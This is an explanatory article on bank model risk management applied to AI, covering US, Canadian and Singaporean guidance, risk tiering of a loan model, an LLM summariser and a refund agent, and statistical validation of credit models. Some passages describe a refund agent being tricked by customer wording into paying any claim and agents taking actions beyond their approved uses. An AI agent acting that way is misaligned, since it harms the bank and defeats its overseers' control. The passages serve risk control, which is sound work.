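# Model risk management applied to AI: how validation, monitoring and documentation serve as evidence of reliability

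## What model risk is and how banks came to manage it

Model risk management is the discipline of finding out how a model can be wrong or misused, testing it independently, monitoring it in use and keeping records that an outsider can check. Banks developed it for the models that help them decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. They now apply it to credit scores produced by machine learning, and are working out how much of it applies to large language models (LLMs) and agents. LLMs train on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Agents are AI systems that can take actions, such as calling software tools.

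A model here is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates people use to make decisions. A credit score, for example, uses a person's income, debts and payment history to estimate their chance of default. The standard US account of how models can fail comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The 2011 guidance counts the report that reaches a manager as part of the model, along with the inputs and the calculation. That makes sense, since a manager can lose as much money by misreading a correct estimate as by relying on a wrong one.

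Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions that rest on a wrong model, or on a sound model that somebody uses wrongly.

### A wrong model and a misused one

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which salaried applicants will default on a $10,000 car loan within a year. The bank lends to 1,000 people whose estimated risk averages 2%, so it expects 20 defaults. If each default costs $6,000, the expected loss is $120,000, and it sets its interest rate to cover that.

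Now suppose a programming error makes the model read some applicants' annual income as monthly income, so their income looks twelve times higher than it is. The true default rate among the people it approves is 5%, so the bank gets 50 defaults and loses $300,000. Here the model is wrong, and the bank could find out in at least two ways, by comparing the model's predictions with the defaults or by checking the code against the specification.

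Without the slip, the same model predicts well for salaried borrowers. A branch manager then starts using it for self-employed applicants, whose incomes fluctuate, and 5% of them default. The bank again loses $300,000 on 1,000 loans, but the model passes every test on salaried borrowers and will keep passing. To catch this problem, somebody has to check which applicants the model is scoring.

The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that a bank can end up misusing a model even without a careless manager, if markets or customers change while the model stays the same. They also asked banks to assess model risk in aggregate, because several models that share a data source or an assumption can all fail at once.

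### From purpose to retirement

Model development starts with a written statement of purpose. For the car-loan score, the purpose might be to estimate the chance that a salaried applicant defaults within twelve months. The model's owner, usually in the business unit that wants the model, is responsible for its use and performance from then on. Developers choose the data and the method, and test the model on both ordinary and extreme inputs. They document how the model works, its assumptions and where it performs badly, in enough detail that someone new to the model can follow it.

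Validation is the critical assessment of whether a model works as expected for its intended use and where its limits lie. The 2011 guidance generally gave this job to people who had not built the model, would not use it and had no stake in the result. Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. In outcomes analysis, they compare its outputs with what actually happened. In ongoing monitoring, they repeat such checks after deployment to see whether the model still performs as expected. Developers may run some of the tests themselves, provided that an independent reviewer critically examines their work and does further validation work.

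Regulators wanted banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Reviewers need all three. An expert validator may have no effect if nobody has to respond to their reports, while an influential validator who can't follow the mathematics may approve whatever the developer explains confidently.

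The bank then largely decides who approves the model, and can give the job to one person or a committee. The model's owner must make sure it goes through approval, and risk-control staff need the authority to restrict its use. If validation finds serious deficiencies, the bank should withhold the model or allow it only under tight limits. If those deficiencies can't be fixed within the existing design, the bank should reject the model. The amount of testing before approval depends on the model's risk tier, a class that reflects how important the model is.

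Once the model is live, its users point out errors that hurt them but tend to accept errors in their favour. A loan officer whose pay depends on volume will complain about a score that refuses too many applicants and say little about one that approves too many. So the bank also needs to monitor the model against limits set in advance. When outcomes keep falling outside those limits, developers adjust or rebuild the model, then test the old and new versions against the same outcomes before switching. A recently retired model stays in the model inventory, the bank's register of each model's owner, uses, risk rating and status.

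Internal audit is separate from this work. Auditors check that the inventory is complete, that validations happen on time and that validators have the right incentives to report bad news. They do not repeat the validations, and an auditor who has done validation work should not then judge the framework as a whole. The board is ultimately responsible and decides how much model risk the bank will tolerate.

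### Why the regulators wrote the 2011 guidance

By 2011 banks were using models for more complicated products and broader purposes, such as measuring risk across a whole firm, partly because of new capital rules based on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's framework. Earlier guidance, including an OCC bulletin of May 2000, had concentrated on validation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC extended the guidance to development, use and governance, reasoning that even a good validation report achieves little if the bank ignores it. One passage reads like a lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, which the agencies did not mention. They wrote that validation is an important check in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic and the data may contain little evidence of stress.

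Much of the lifecycle above comes from that document. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. The board or its delegates were to approve the policies and review them annually. The inventory was to list each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible people and validation dates. Banks that bought models had to validate their own use of them. If the vendor kept the code secret, as is now common with LLMs, banks were to rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how outputs respond to changed inputs.

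The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. As the guidance spread widely, banks and examiners may have begun to apply it more strictly. The law firm Orrick reports in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance led to heavy spending on validation cycles and documentation, and that industry feedback and OCC commentary described banks and examiners as applying it more rigidly than intended. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, as it notes in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

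### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies rescinded the 2011 guidance and replaced it with a shorter text, the current version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* ("the 2026 guidance"). The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The 2026 guidance keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but omits much of the detail around them.

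| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules without such theory fall outside |
| Harm in view | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
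| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in total assets |
| Periodic review | At least yearly for each model | Timing varies with the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review counts for more than the organisation chart |
| Board and internal audit | Lists of specific duties | Clear roles and accountability, in general terms |

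Orrick gives the earlier size threshold as $1 billion, but the text the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 had none. A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it has many complicated models.

The narrower idea of harm matters more for AI than the narrower definition of a model. If a credit model wrongly refuses a thousand good applicants, the bank forgoes some profit and the applicants go without loans. Defining harm by its financial consequences, in a document about the risks banks face, gives little weight to the applicants' loss. The older, broader sense, harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, suits AI systems better because so much of the harm they can do falls on people other than their owners.

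The agencies addressed AI in a footnote, which excludes generative AI (which produces content such as text) and agentic AI (which takes actions) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI remains in scope, so the guidance covers a machine-learning model that estimates default risk but not an LLM that drafts replies to customers. Spreadsheets are excluded for a different reason, which is that simple arithmetic needs less control than a model. Nobody has suggested that this is true of an agent with access to a payment system. In the same footnote, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance omits. They did not explain how a bank should treat a mixed system, such as a credit model that uses an LLM's summary of an applicant's documents as an input. On a strict reading, the guidance covers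 the credit model but not the summary, even though an error in the summary carries into the score.

Regulators are still paying attention to these systems. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The agencies also announced in April that they would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

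### How much force the guidance has

The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies wrote that a bank's non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC had already taken a similar position in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), which confirmed that guidance lacks the force of law and that OCC examiners would not criticise a bank for departing from it. The FDIC qualified the new statement in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), writing that non-compliance "alone" would not result in criticism.

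In another footnote, the agencies reserved the right to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor model risk management. Four months later, the OCC and FDIC narrowed the meaning of that phrase in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). A practice now qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or is likely, if it continues, to do so or to threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. The faulty car-loan score cost its bank $180,000 more than expected, which is 0.0006% of the balance sheet for a bank with $30 billion in assets. A model can be wrong by a factor of two and a half and still fall far below the threshold, so the absence of a regulator's complaint is poor evidence that a model works.

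Opponents of the rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. The dispute continues. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticism, citing risks that AI makes worse.

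The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) that the rule took effect on 2 November, but that the Federal Reserve has adopted similar standards only through guidance and state supervisors have not changed their approach. Examiners can still require a bank to correct an actual violation of banking law without showing material financial harm, and they keep their discretion over the bank's ratings.

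### Evidence and procedure

With less outside pressure, what a bank's own model risk work can establish matters more. Some of that work directly tests whether outputs are reliable. If the car-loan model predicts 20 defaults in 1,000 loans and the bank sees 23, chance could easily explain the difference, but 50 defaults would mean something is wrong. A review of conceptual soundness is less direct evidence, though it can give reasons to expect good performance on cases the tests never covered. Agreement with a second model is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models may have learned from the same flawed data. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks against taking false comfort from such agreement.

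Banks also keep inventory entries, committee minutes and records of validations finished on schedule, but these don't show whether the models are any good. A bank can complete all 200 of its validations by the due date and still have 200 bad models. Regulators recognized this problem in 2011, at least for the people doing the validation. They wanted banks to judge validators' independence "by actions and outcomes", and they looked for cases in which a validation had changed a model. Such cases show that challenge has some effect, but they don't provide an error rate. Still, paperwork sometimes reveals problems that accuracy tests cannot. In the example of the self-employed borrowers, the model passed every test on salaried applicants, and the quickest way to spot the misuse was to compare the one-line statement of purpose with a list of the people the bank was scoring.

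Each of these activities, from a back-test to a signature, counts as evidence only if its result would have been different had the model been unreliable. An activity's name is not a reliable guide to whether it is evidence or bureaucracy.

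## Deciding how risky a model is before it is used

A bank with several hundred models can't test them all equally hard, so before each model goes into use, somebody has to judge how much harm it could do. That judgement determines how deeply validators test the model, who approves it and how often the bank checks it afterwards. If the bank rates a dangerous model as harmless, it will test that model lightly and may not discover the mistake until the model has caused harm.

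### Three systems at one bank

A hypothetical bank is about to introduce three AI systems. One, the loan-default model, estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within twelve months. It is a gradient-boosted model, meaning it adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. It scores 100,000 applications a year for loans averaging $10,000. If the bank made all these loans, it would expect 4,000 of them (4%) to default. The bank decides 60,000 applications automatically, using fixed cut-offs on the score, and loan officers decide the other 40,000.

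The file summariser is an LLM that reads the payslips, bank statements and letters in those 40,000 files and writes a one-page summary for the officer.

The refund agent handles about 30,000 fee refund requests a year. A small LLM reads each request and looks up the account, then refunds up to $200 without prior employee approval, refuses, or passes the case to staff.

### From spotting a model to assigning a tier

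*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets out the whole risk assessment. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks.

Someone first has to recognise that a system is a model. Nobody will overlook the loan-default model, but customer-service managers may think of the refund agent as a feature of their software. OSFI defines a model broadly, as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. The loan-default model, the summariser and the refund agent all fit this definition, but the 2026 US guidance does not cover the last two. OSFI expects institutions to survey their departments periodically for new models, but a survey finds only what people report. The bank can find some unreported models by comparing the survey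 answers with its software invoices.

The bank then triages its models, keeping a basic record of those with negligible risk and entering the others in the inventory with a provisional rating. Each inventory entry states the model's approved uses and limitations. Listing forbidden uses too helps, because it makes it harder for a manager to argue that a new use is close enough to an approved one. The bank might forbid using the loan-default model for business loans, using the summariser to recommend a decision, and letting the refund agent change a customer's payment details.

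The bank then rates inherent risk, the risk before any controls. OSFI wants the rating to combine quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the loan portfolio, with qualitative ones, such as purpose, complexity or autonomy, data reliability and effects on customers. Leaving controls out keeps the rating from relying on controls that may not work. If the bank gave the summariser a low rating because officers can check the original documents, it would review the summariser rarely and might never find out whether officers do check them.

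The rating puts the model in a tier, which determines the work that follows. The example bank might use these tiers:

| Tier | Testing before use | Approver | Routine monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Full independent validation, including attempts to make the system fail | Model risk committee | Monthly |
| Medium | Independent review of the design and the main tests | Head of model risk | Quarterly |
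| Low | Developers' own tests, with spot checks by a validator | Head of the department that owns the model | Yearly |

OSFI leaves the number of tiers, the weights and the intervals to each institution. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gives similar freedom, and its *PS6/23* confirms that firms can choose the factors that determine a model's complexity. Two banks may therefore rate the same model differently, one "high" and the other "medium", so the label means little to an outsider who hasn't seen the criteria.

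### How the weights change the ranking

The bank scores each system from 1 to 5 on four factors. Impact reflects the money involved: $1 billion of requested loans for the default model, $400 million for the summariser, and at most $6 million a year in refunds for the agent at its expected volume. The agent scores high on irreversibility because customers may spend a mistaken refund before anyone notices. Both totals below can range from 6 to 30, and the bank puts any system scoring 20 or more in the high tier.

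| | Impact | Complexity | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Total with complexity counted three times | Total with autonomy and irreversibility counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-default model | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| File summariser | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 15 |
| Refund agent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 19 | 22 |

When complexity carries the most weight, the summariser ranks first and the agent last. The two swap places if autonomy and irreversibility carry the most weight instead, so the agent moves into the high tier and the summariser drops to medium, even though the systems have not changed.

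There are good reasons to give complexity less weight. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body, told Singapore's financial regulator in a consultation response that complexity is an unreliable main measure of risk, and that oversight should follow a system's use and impact (ASIFMA, 2026). Such a rule would also save its members work, but the argument holds for the summariser, which has billions of parameters but can't make payments. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, propose tiering agents by autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much an agent can reach when it fails. Under their scheme, an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the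 same LLM.

Complexity still matters, because errors are harder to find in a complex system. The second set of weights also has a weakness, because adding up points lets a high score for autonomy make up for very small stakes. This is how an agent handling $6 million outranks a model handling $1 billion.

Nagaraj and Lee avoid this by calculating expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that customers discover wording that makes the refund agent pay any claim. If they do, $500,000 goes out before staff notice, and the bank never recovers 90% of it. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $9,000 a year. If the payment system caps all refunds at $10,000 a day and staff check the total every evening, the expected loss falls to $180.

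The cap complicates the idea of inherent risk, because the bank has to decide whether to treat the cap as a control or as part of the agent. The bank can reasonably count a limit in the payment system as part of the agent's design if the agent can't change it. It should not count a prompt instruction to keep refunds small, because an LLM may fail to follow it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a harm is irreversible and large enough, no amount of detection or later correction makes an agent acceptable. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, so the result is nearly true by definition. It still gives designers a useful rule, which is to remove the agent's permission to take the action or to send the action down a separate path with its own authorisation.

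Another way to keep a total from hiding a serious risk is to let a single high score set the tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and put any agent with a 3 in the top tier. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated data. The file summariser would be too, as would almost anything else in a bank that reads customer records. Four of their seven example systems are in the top tier and none are in the bottom one, so the rule may do little to help a bank decide which systems its validators should focus on.

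Their examples also show how much a score depends on who assigns it. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as capable of executing financial actions, yet give their example a 1 for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. The example ends up in the middle tier, but read literally, the rubric gives an agent with full authority to execute transactions a 3, which puts it in the top tier. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective. The example bank has the same problem with its loan-default model. Its 3 for irreversibility is a compromise between a wrong refusal, which the bank can reconsider, and a bad loan, which it can't take back. Scoring the worse case at 5 raises the second total from 20 to 24, above the agent's. Having two people score separately would at least reveal such disagreements.

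None of this shows that the ratings predict harm. Liu and colleagues scored typical configurations rather than real deployments, and Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative. A bank could check its ratings after a few years by comparing them with the losses and errors that followed, though it would have to allow for the extra scrutiny that high-tier models receive.

### Systems that don't fit one inventory entry

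Suppose the bank also starts using the summariser's LLM to draft marketing emails. A single rating for the LLM would subject loan files and emails to the same tests, though they need different ones. Institutions raised this problem with OSFI during its consultation. Munipalle, in a covering letter also titled *Guideline E-23*, replied for OSFI that they could consider how they apply a model when they rate it. Singapore's draft guidelines separately defined a model, a system built from one or more models, and a use case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

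It is best to rate each use and also give the LLM its own inventory entry, because a supplier's update can change every use on the same day. ASIFMA warned that listing every agent on a shared system separately could make an inventory unmanageable, and asked for shorter records for low-risk uses, which seems a fair compromise. A bank with one LLM and 60 uses would have 61 entries, most of them a few lines long, and could see at once which uses an update affects.

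Agents are harder to rate because their behaviour can change while their inventory entry stays the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that traditional inventories assume a model's inputs, transformations and outputs are known at registration, whereas an agent may take different actions in response to identical prompts. An agent may also start calling new tools after a change to its prompt, so *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends basing materiality on observed behaviour as well as documented use. For the refund agent, the bank would compare the logs with the inventory entry. If the logs show the agent changing customers' addresses, the bank should rate it again, whatever its approved uses are.

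A self-learning model keeps adjusting itself to new data, so an institution has to decide when it has changed enough to count as a different model. OSFI leaves institutions to set their own criteria for a material change. An institution should compare each new version with the one it validated, because small weekly changes can add up. Suppose the loan-default model refits itself every week, and the bank re-rates it if more than 2% of a fixed set of test applicants switch between approval and refusal. If 0.5% switch each week, all in the same direction, a comparison with the previous week never reaches the limit, but after ten weeks 5% of applicants would get a different answer from the one the validated version gave.

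AI in purchased software may escape assessment. The refund agent, for example, could arrive as an upgrade to a customer-service package that the bank has used for years. ASIFMA wanted Singapore's guidelines limited to AI that institutions buy directly, because so many suppliers now use AI somewhere in their services. The final guidelines still hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). They take effect in October 2027, with a further year for some sections, and the regulator plans to consult again on agents in 2027 (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

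OSFI is similarly strict. Munipalle made no exception for suppliers who won't share documentation, and wrote that a review of a purchased model should include the models that feed into it. The law firm Torys warns in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) that many AI suppliers may not yet be able to meet such demands. A bank whose supplier can't meet them can ask for better contract terms, restrict the product's use or buy something else.

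### When models share data or a supplier

Ratings of individual models can all be correct and still understate the total risk. Suppose the loan-default model and the summariser both need the applicant's income. Officers see 1,000 badly scanned files, and each system has a 5% chance of getting the figure wrong in each file. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong in two or three files. In about 95 others, one system is wrong, so the officer may notice that the figures disagree. If both systems take the income from the same document-reading service, both are wrong in about 50 files, and the officer sees matching figures in all of them.

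Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank should give itself no credit for diversification across agents that share an underlying LLM, because their failures have a correlation close to one. This correlation is a cautious assumption, not a measurement. An update that causes an LLM to make more numerical errors might ruin loan summaries without affecting marketing emails. Still, a bank that doesn't know the correlation has little reason to assume it is low.

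The inventory should record what each model depends on, so that the bank can list every model that would fail if a given supplier or data source failed. The bank can then rate the shared component at least as high as the riskiest use that relies on it. Thirty low-tier uses of one LLM may also together deserve a higher rating than any one of them alone.

### Approval, refusal and exceptions

For OSFI, approval means judging both whether the model suits its intended use and whether its rating and residual risk (the risk left after controls) are correct. If validators find nothing serious in the loan-default model, the committee can approve it for personal loans and set a date for the next review.

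In other cases, the bank should attach conditions to its approval. If the summariser tends to omit the second income in joint applications, the bank could approve it for single applicants only. If the refund agent's supplier refuses to provide a log of payments, the bank should reject the agent, because it could not find mistaken refunds.

OSFI also allows approval of a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating controls or the model's stakeholders justify its use. Justification is the weaker safeguard because it is only an argument, not a control that validators can test, and the stakeholders include the people who want to use the model.

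Sometimes a bank wants to use a model before validation is complete. Institutions asked OSFI for a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after deployment. Munipalle refused, but institutions may still set an exceptions policy for "limited and specific applications". For the refund agent, an exception might allow 500 refunds of up to $50 over 60 days, with an employee approving each one, which would limit the bank's losses on those refunds to $25,000. Munipalle cautioned that a model running outside the normal production environment may be riskier than expected because the usual controls are missing, so the payment system needs to enforce the pilot's limits.

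The pilot would produce useful evidence about small refunds under supervision, but much less about how the agent behaves unsupervised with a $200 limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes the status "unprofiled" for agents whose reliability nobody can yet vouch for, and treats it as a finding that requires a fix, a suspension or a documented decision to accept high risk. The bank should handle exceptions with the same discipline, naming the person who accepts the risk and having the agent's payment permission expire on day 60, so that continuing the pilot requires a new decision.

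## Testing a predictive model: design, data and outcomes

The example bank put its loan-default model in the high tier, so validators must test it fully before the bank uses it. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how banks do this, based on more than a decade of work under the 2011 guidance. Validators need a review of conceptual soundness as well as an outcomes analysis, because comparing predictions with outcomes can't reveal an error that is also in the outcome data.

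### The data and the target

Validators first check the data for missing, impossible and inconsistent values. Suppose 6% of the training records have no income and the developers filled the gaps with the median. If borrowers with no recorded income default at 7% and everyone else at 3.8%, filling in the median hides the first group's higher risk. Validators also check outliers against the borrower's file, because an income of $900,000 may be a surgeon's actual income or a typing error.

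Lineage is the path a figure takes from its source to the model. Validators can check it by drawing 200 loans at random and tracing each income back through every system to the payslip. This would catch software that reads annual income as monthly. If all 200 match, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 1,500 applications a year.

The target is the outcome the model learns to predict, and "default within twelve months" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the developers count a loan as a default once payments are 90 days late. Of 5,000 loans, 200 reach that point, and the bank reschedules another 60 before they do. The default rate is 4% on the developers' definition and 5.2% if rescheduled loans count. A model that learns the narrower target can pass every later test and still understate how many borrowers have trouble repaying. Developers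 make a similar mistake if they count loans less than twelve months old as non-defaults.

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information it won't have when it makes a real decision. This can easily happen with bank databases because they often overwrite old values. If the "account balance" field holds today's balance instead of the balance on the application date, it will be low for people who have already defaulted, and the model will seem to predict defaults that the balance already reflects. Validators can rebuild each input as it stood on the application date and see whether performance drops.

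Leakage can also come from the way developers split their data. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, criticises the common practice of choosing inputs on the whole dataset before setting aside a test set, because the choice has then already used the test outcomes. A similar problem arises when a borrower has one loan in the training set and another in the test set, so both loans should go in the same set.

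### Rebuilding the model and building a simpler one

Alaghmandan and Streltchenko (2024), who work for the Canadian supervisor OSFI, write in *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* that a model's documentation must be detailed enough for a third party to replicate the model's development. The obvious way to check this is to have a third party attempt the replication using the documentation.

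In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reproduced a 2013 study he had co-authored on a German bank's credit applications. All 41 coefficients of the rebuilt acceptance model matched the published ones to three decimal places, but only after Bücker recovered the data-preparation rules from the original scripts. Three of those rules were impossible to infer from the published text. The rebuild also exposed two errors in the original preparation, one in the coding of age and one in a duration variable whose categories differed between accepted and rejected applicants. Neither error changed the conclusions. A matching rebuild shows that the instructions are complete, but it also reproduces any mistakes in them.

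Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend refitting the model on resampled data and with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random steps in training. Validators should compare individual decisions as well as averages. Twenty refits of the loan-default model might rank borrowers about equally well, while 4% of applicants are approved by some versions and refused by others, so the decision for those applicants depends partly on chance.

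A challenger model is a rival that validators build for comparison. For the loan-default model, logistic regression is a natural choice. It adds up weighted inputs to estimate the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). Sudjianto and Zhang want the more complex model to demonstrably improve on such a rival. Suppose each model picks the safest 8,000 of 10,000 test loans, and 210 of the boosted model's picks default against 220 of the challenger's. At a loss of $6,000 per default, the boosted model saves $60,000, if the difference isn't due to chance. The bank has to weigh that against the difficulty of checking several hundred trees and the need for separate tools to explain individual scores.

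Validators can learn the most from applicants on whom the two models disagree sharply. Reading 50 of those applicants' files may reveal a pattern that one model has missed or a data error that affects only one of them.

### Ranking borrowers and getting the level right

A model that predicts loan defaults has to rank risky borrowers above safe ones and also get the probabilities right, and it can do one without the other. Suppose a simplified model sorts 1,000 borrowers into two bands, with a predicted risk of 2% for 800 of them and 12% for the other 200. If 16 borrowers in the safer band and 24 in the riskier band then default, the default rates match the predictions exactly.

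Discrimination is a model's ability to rank borrowers by risk, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In this example, the 40 defaulters and 960 borrowers who repaid form 38,400 pairs. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in 18,816 pairs and the two tie in 16,768, so the AUC is (18,816 + 8,384) / 38,400, or 0.71.

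A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 12% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 12% should default. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A lower score is better. A borrower with a 12% risk who repays adds 0.12², or 0.0144, to the sum being averaged, and one who defaults adds 0.88², or 0.7744.

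| Prediction | AUC | Expected defaults (actual: 40) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 12% | 0.71 | 40 | 0.0368 |
| 4% and 24% | 0.71 | 80 | 0.0400 |
| 4% for everyone | 0.50 | 40 | 0.0384 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0400 |

Doubling every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged, but the bank then expects twice as many defaults as occur and may refuse good borrowers or overcharge them. The Brier score reflects this error but is hard to interpret when defaults are rare. The doubled predictions score no better than a model that predicts no defaults at all, and the best and worst scores in the table differ by only 0.0032. A Brier score of 0.04 is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy unless the bank also reports the score of a trivial model for comparison.

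Rare defaults make the AUC unstable too. Camacho simulated a classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases each. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 when 30% of the cases were positive, but from 0.77 to 0.89 when only 1% were, or ten cases per set. Ten defaults are too few to rank two models, no matter how many repaid loans the test set contains.

### Testing on later loans

If validators pick test loans at random from the same years as the training loans, both sets reflect the same economic conditions. Out-of-time testing uses later loans. Camacho recommends a gap between the training and test loans as long as the model will run without an update. Outcomes also take time to observe. Training a model on loans made up to the end of 2022 requires twelve-month outcomes through the end of 2023, so the bank could not have used the model before 2024. Testing it on loans made in 2024 reproduces that delay.

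Suppose the AUC falls from 0.78 on the training years to 0.75 on the later loans. The model may have got worse, or the later applicants may be more alike and so harder to rank. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured how much the AUC moves when the relation between score and outcome stays the same. The data came from 1.3 million Freddie Mac mortgages, and the models predicted early repayment, not default. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of repayments, held the relation fixed and redrew which loans repaid early. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC in 2004–2015 (95% interval 57–100%) and 70% in 2016–2025 (48–100%). The intervals are wide, but the results suggest that a modest fall in AUC is weak evidence that the model has got worse.

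A more informative test is to fit a line through the results, with actual log-odds equal to *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds. If *b* is 1 and *a* is above 0, the model ranks and spaces borrowers properly but predicts too few defaults overall. If *b* is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences between borrowers, as Xu's main model did at the start, with a slope of 0.76. A bank can correct the overall level of its predictions without rebuilding the model, but a change in the slope calls for a review of what the model has learned.

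*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that more than one adjustment will match a given overall default rate. If the two-band model has to average 4.6% instead of 4%, the bank could raise both predictions by 15%, to 2.3% and 13.8%, or add 0.6 percentage points to each, giving 2.6% and 12.6%. Both versions predict 46 defaults, but they imply different prices for safe and risky borrowers, so validators need to check each band again.

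### Are 230 defaults too many?

Back-testing compares a model's predictions with what later happened. For example, a model might give each of 5,000 later loans a 4% risk of default. It therefore predicts 200 defaults, but the bank sees 230.

If defaults are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 13.9. The excess of 30 is then about 2.2 standard deviations, and a sound model would produce 230 or more defaults a little under 2% of the time. The usual one-sided test rejects the model if the default rate reaches *p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the predicted risk and *n* the number of loans. Here the threshold is 4.46%, or 223 defaults, so the model fails with 230.

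But defaults aren't independent. A rise in unemployment hurts many borrowers at once. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, represent this by giving each borrower a creditworthiness of

√ρ × *y* + √(1 − ρ) × *u*

where *y* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, *u* is the borrower's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between borrowers. Someone defaults if the total falls below a cut-off, set so that the long-run default rate equals the prediction.

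With a correlation of 5%, a year in which the economy is one standard deviation worse than average raises each borrower's risk of default from 4% to about 5.9%. The bank would then see about 290 defaults even if its model were sound. Over all possible years, a bank with a sound model would see 230 or more defaults in about three years out of ten. To keep false alarms at 5%, the bank would have to raise its limit from 223 defaults to about 390. A correlation of only 1% would still raise the limit to about 280, so 230 defaults would not be enough to reject the model even if defaults were only slightly correlated.

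When defaults are correlated, adding more loans does not make the ordinary test more reliable. In simulations with a 5% correlation and a 5% predicted risk, Casellina and colleagues found that the test rejected sound models 21.9% of the time with 500 borrowers and 36.8% of the time with 10,000, instead of the intended 5%. The test treats each borrower as a separate piece of evidence, even though they all lived through the same year. Defaults can be correlated even if no borrower's default causes another's. *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (2026) uses a model in which defaults are independent given each month's default probability, and movements in that probability are enough to make defaults look correlated over longer periods.

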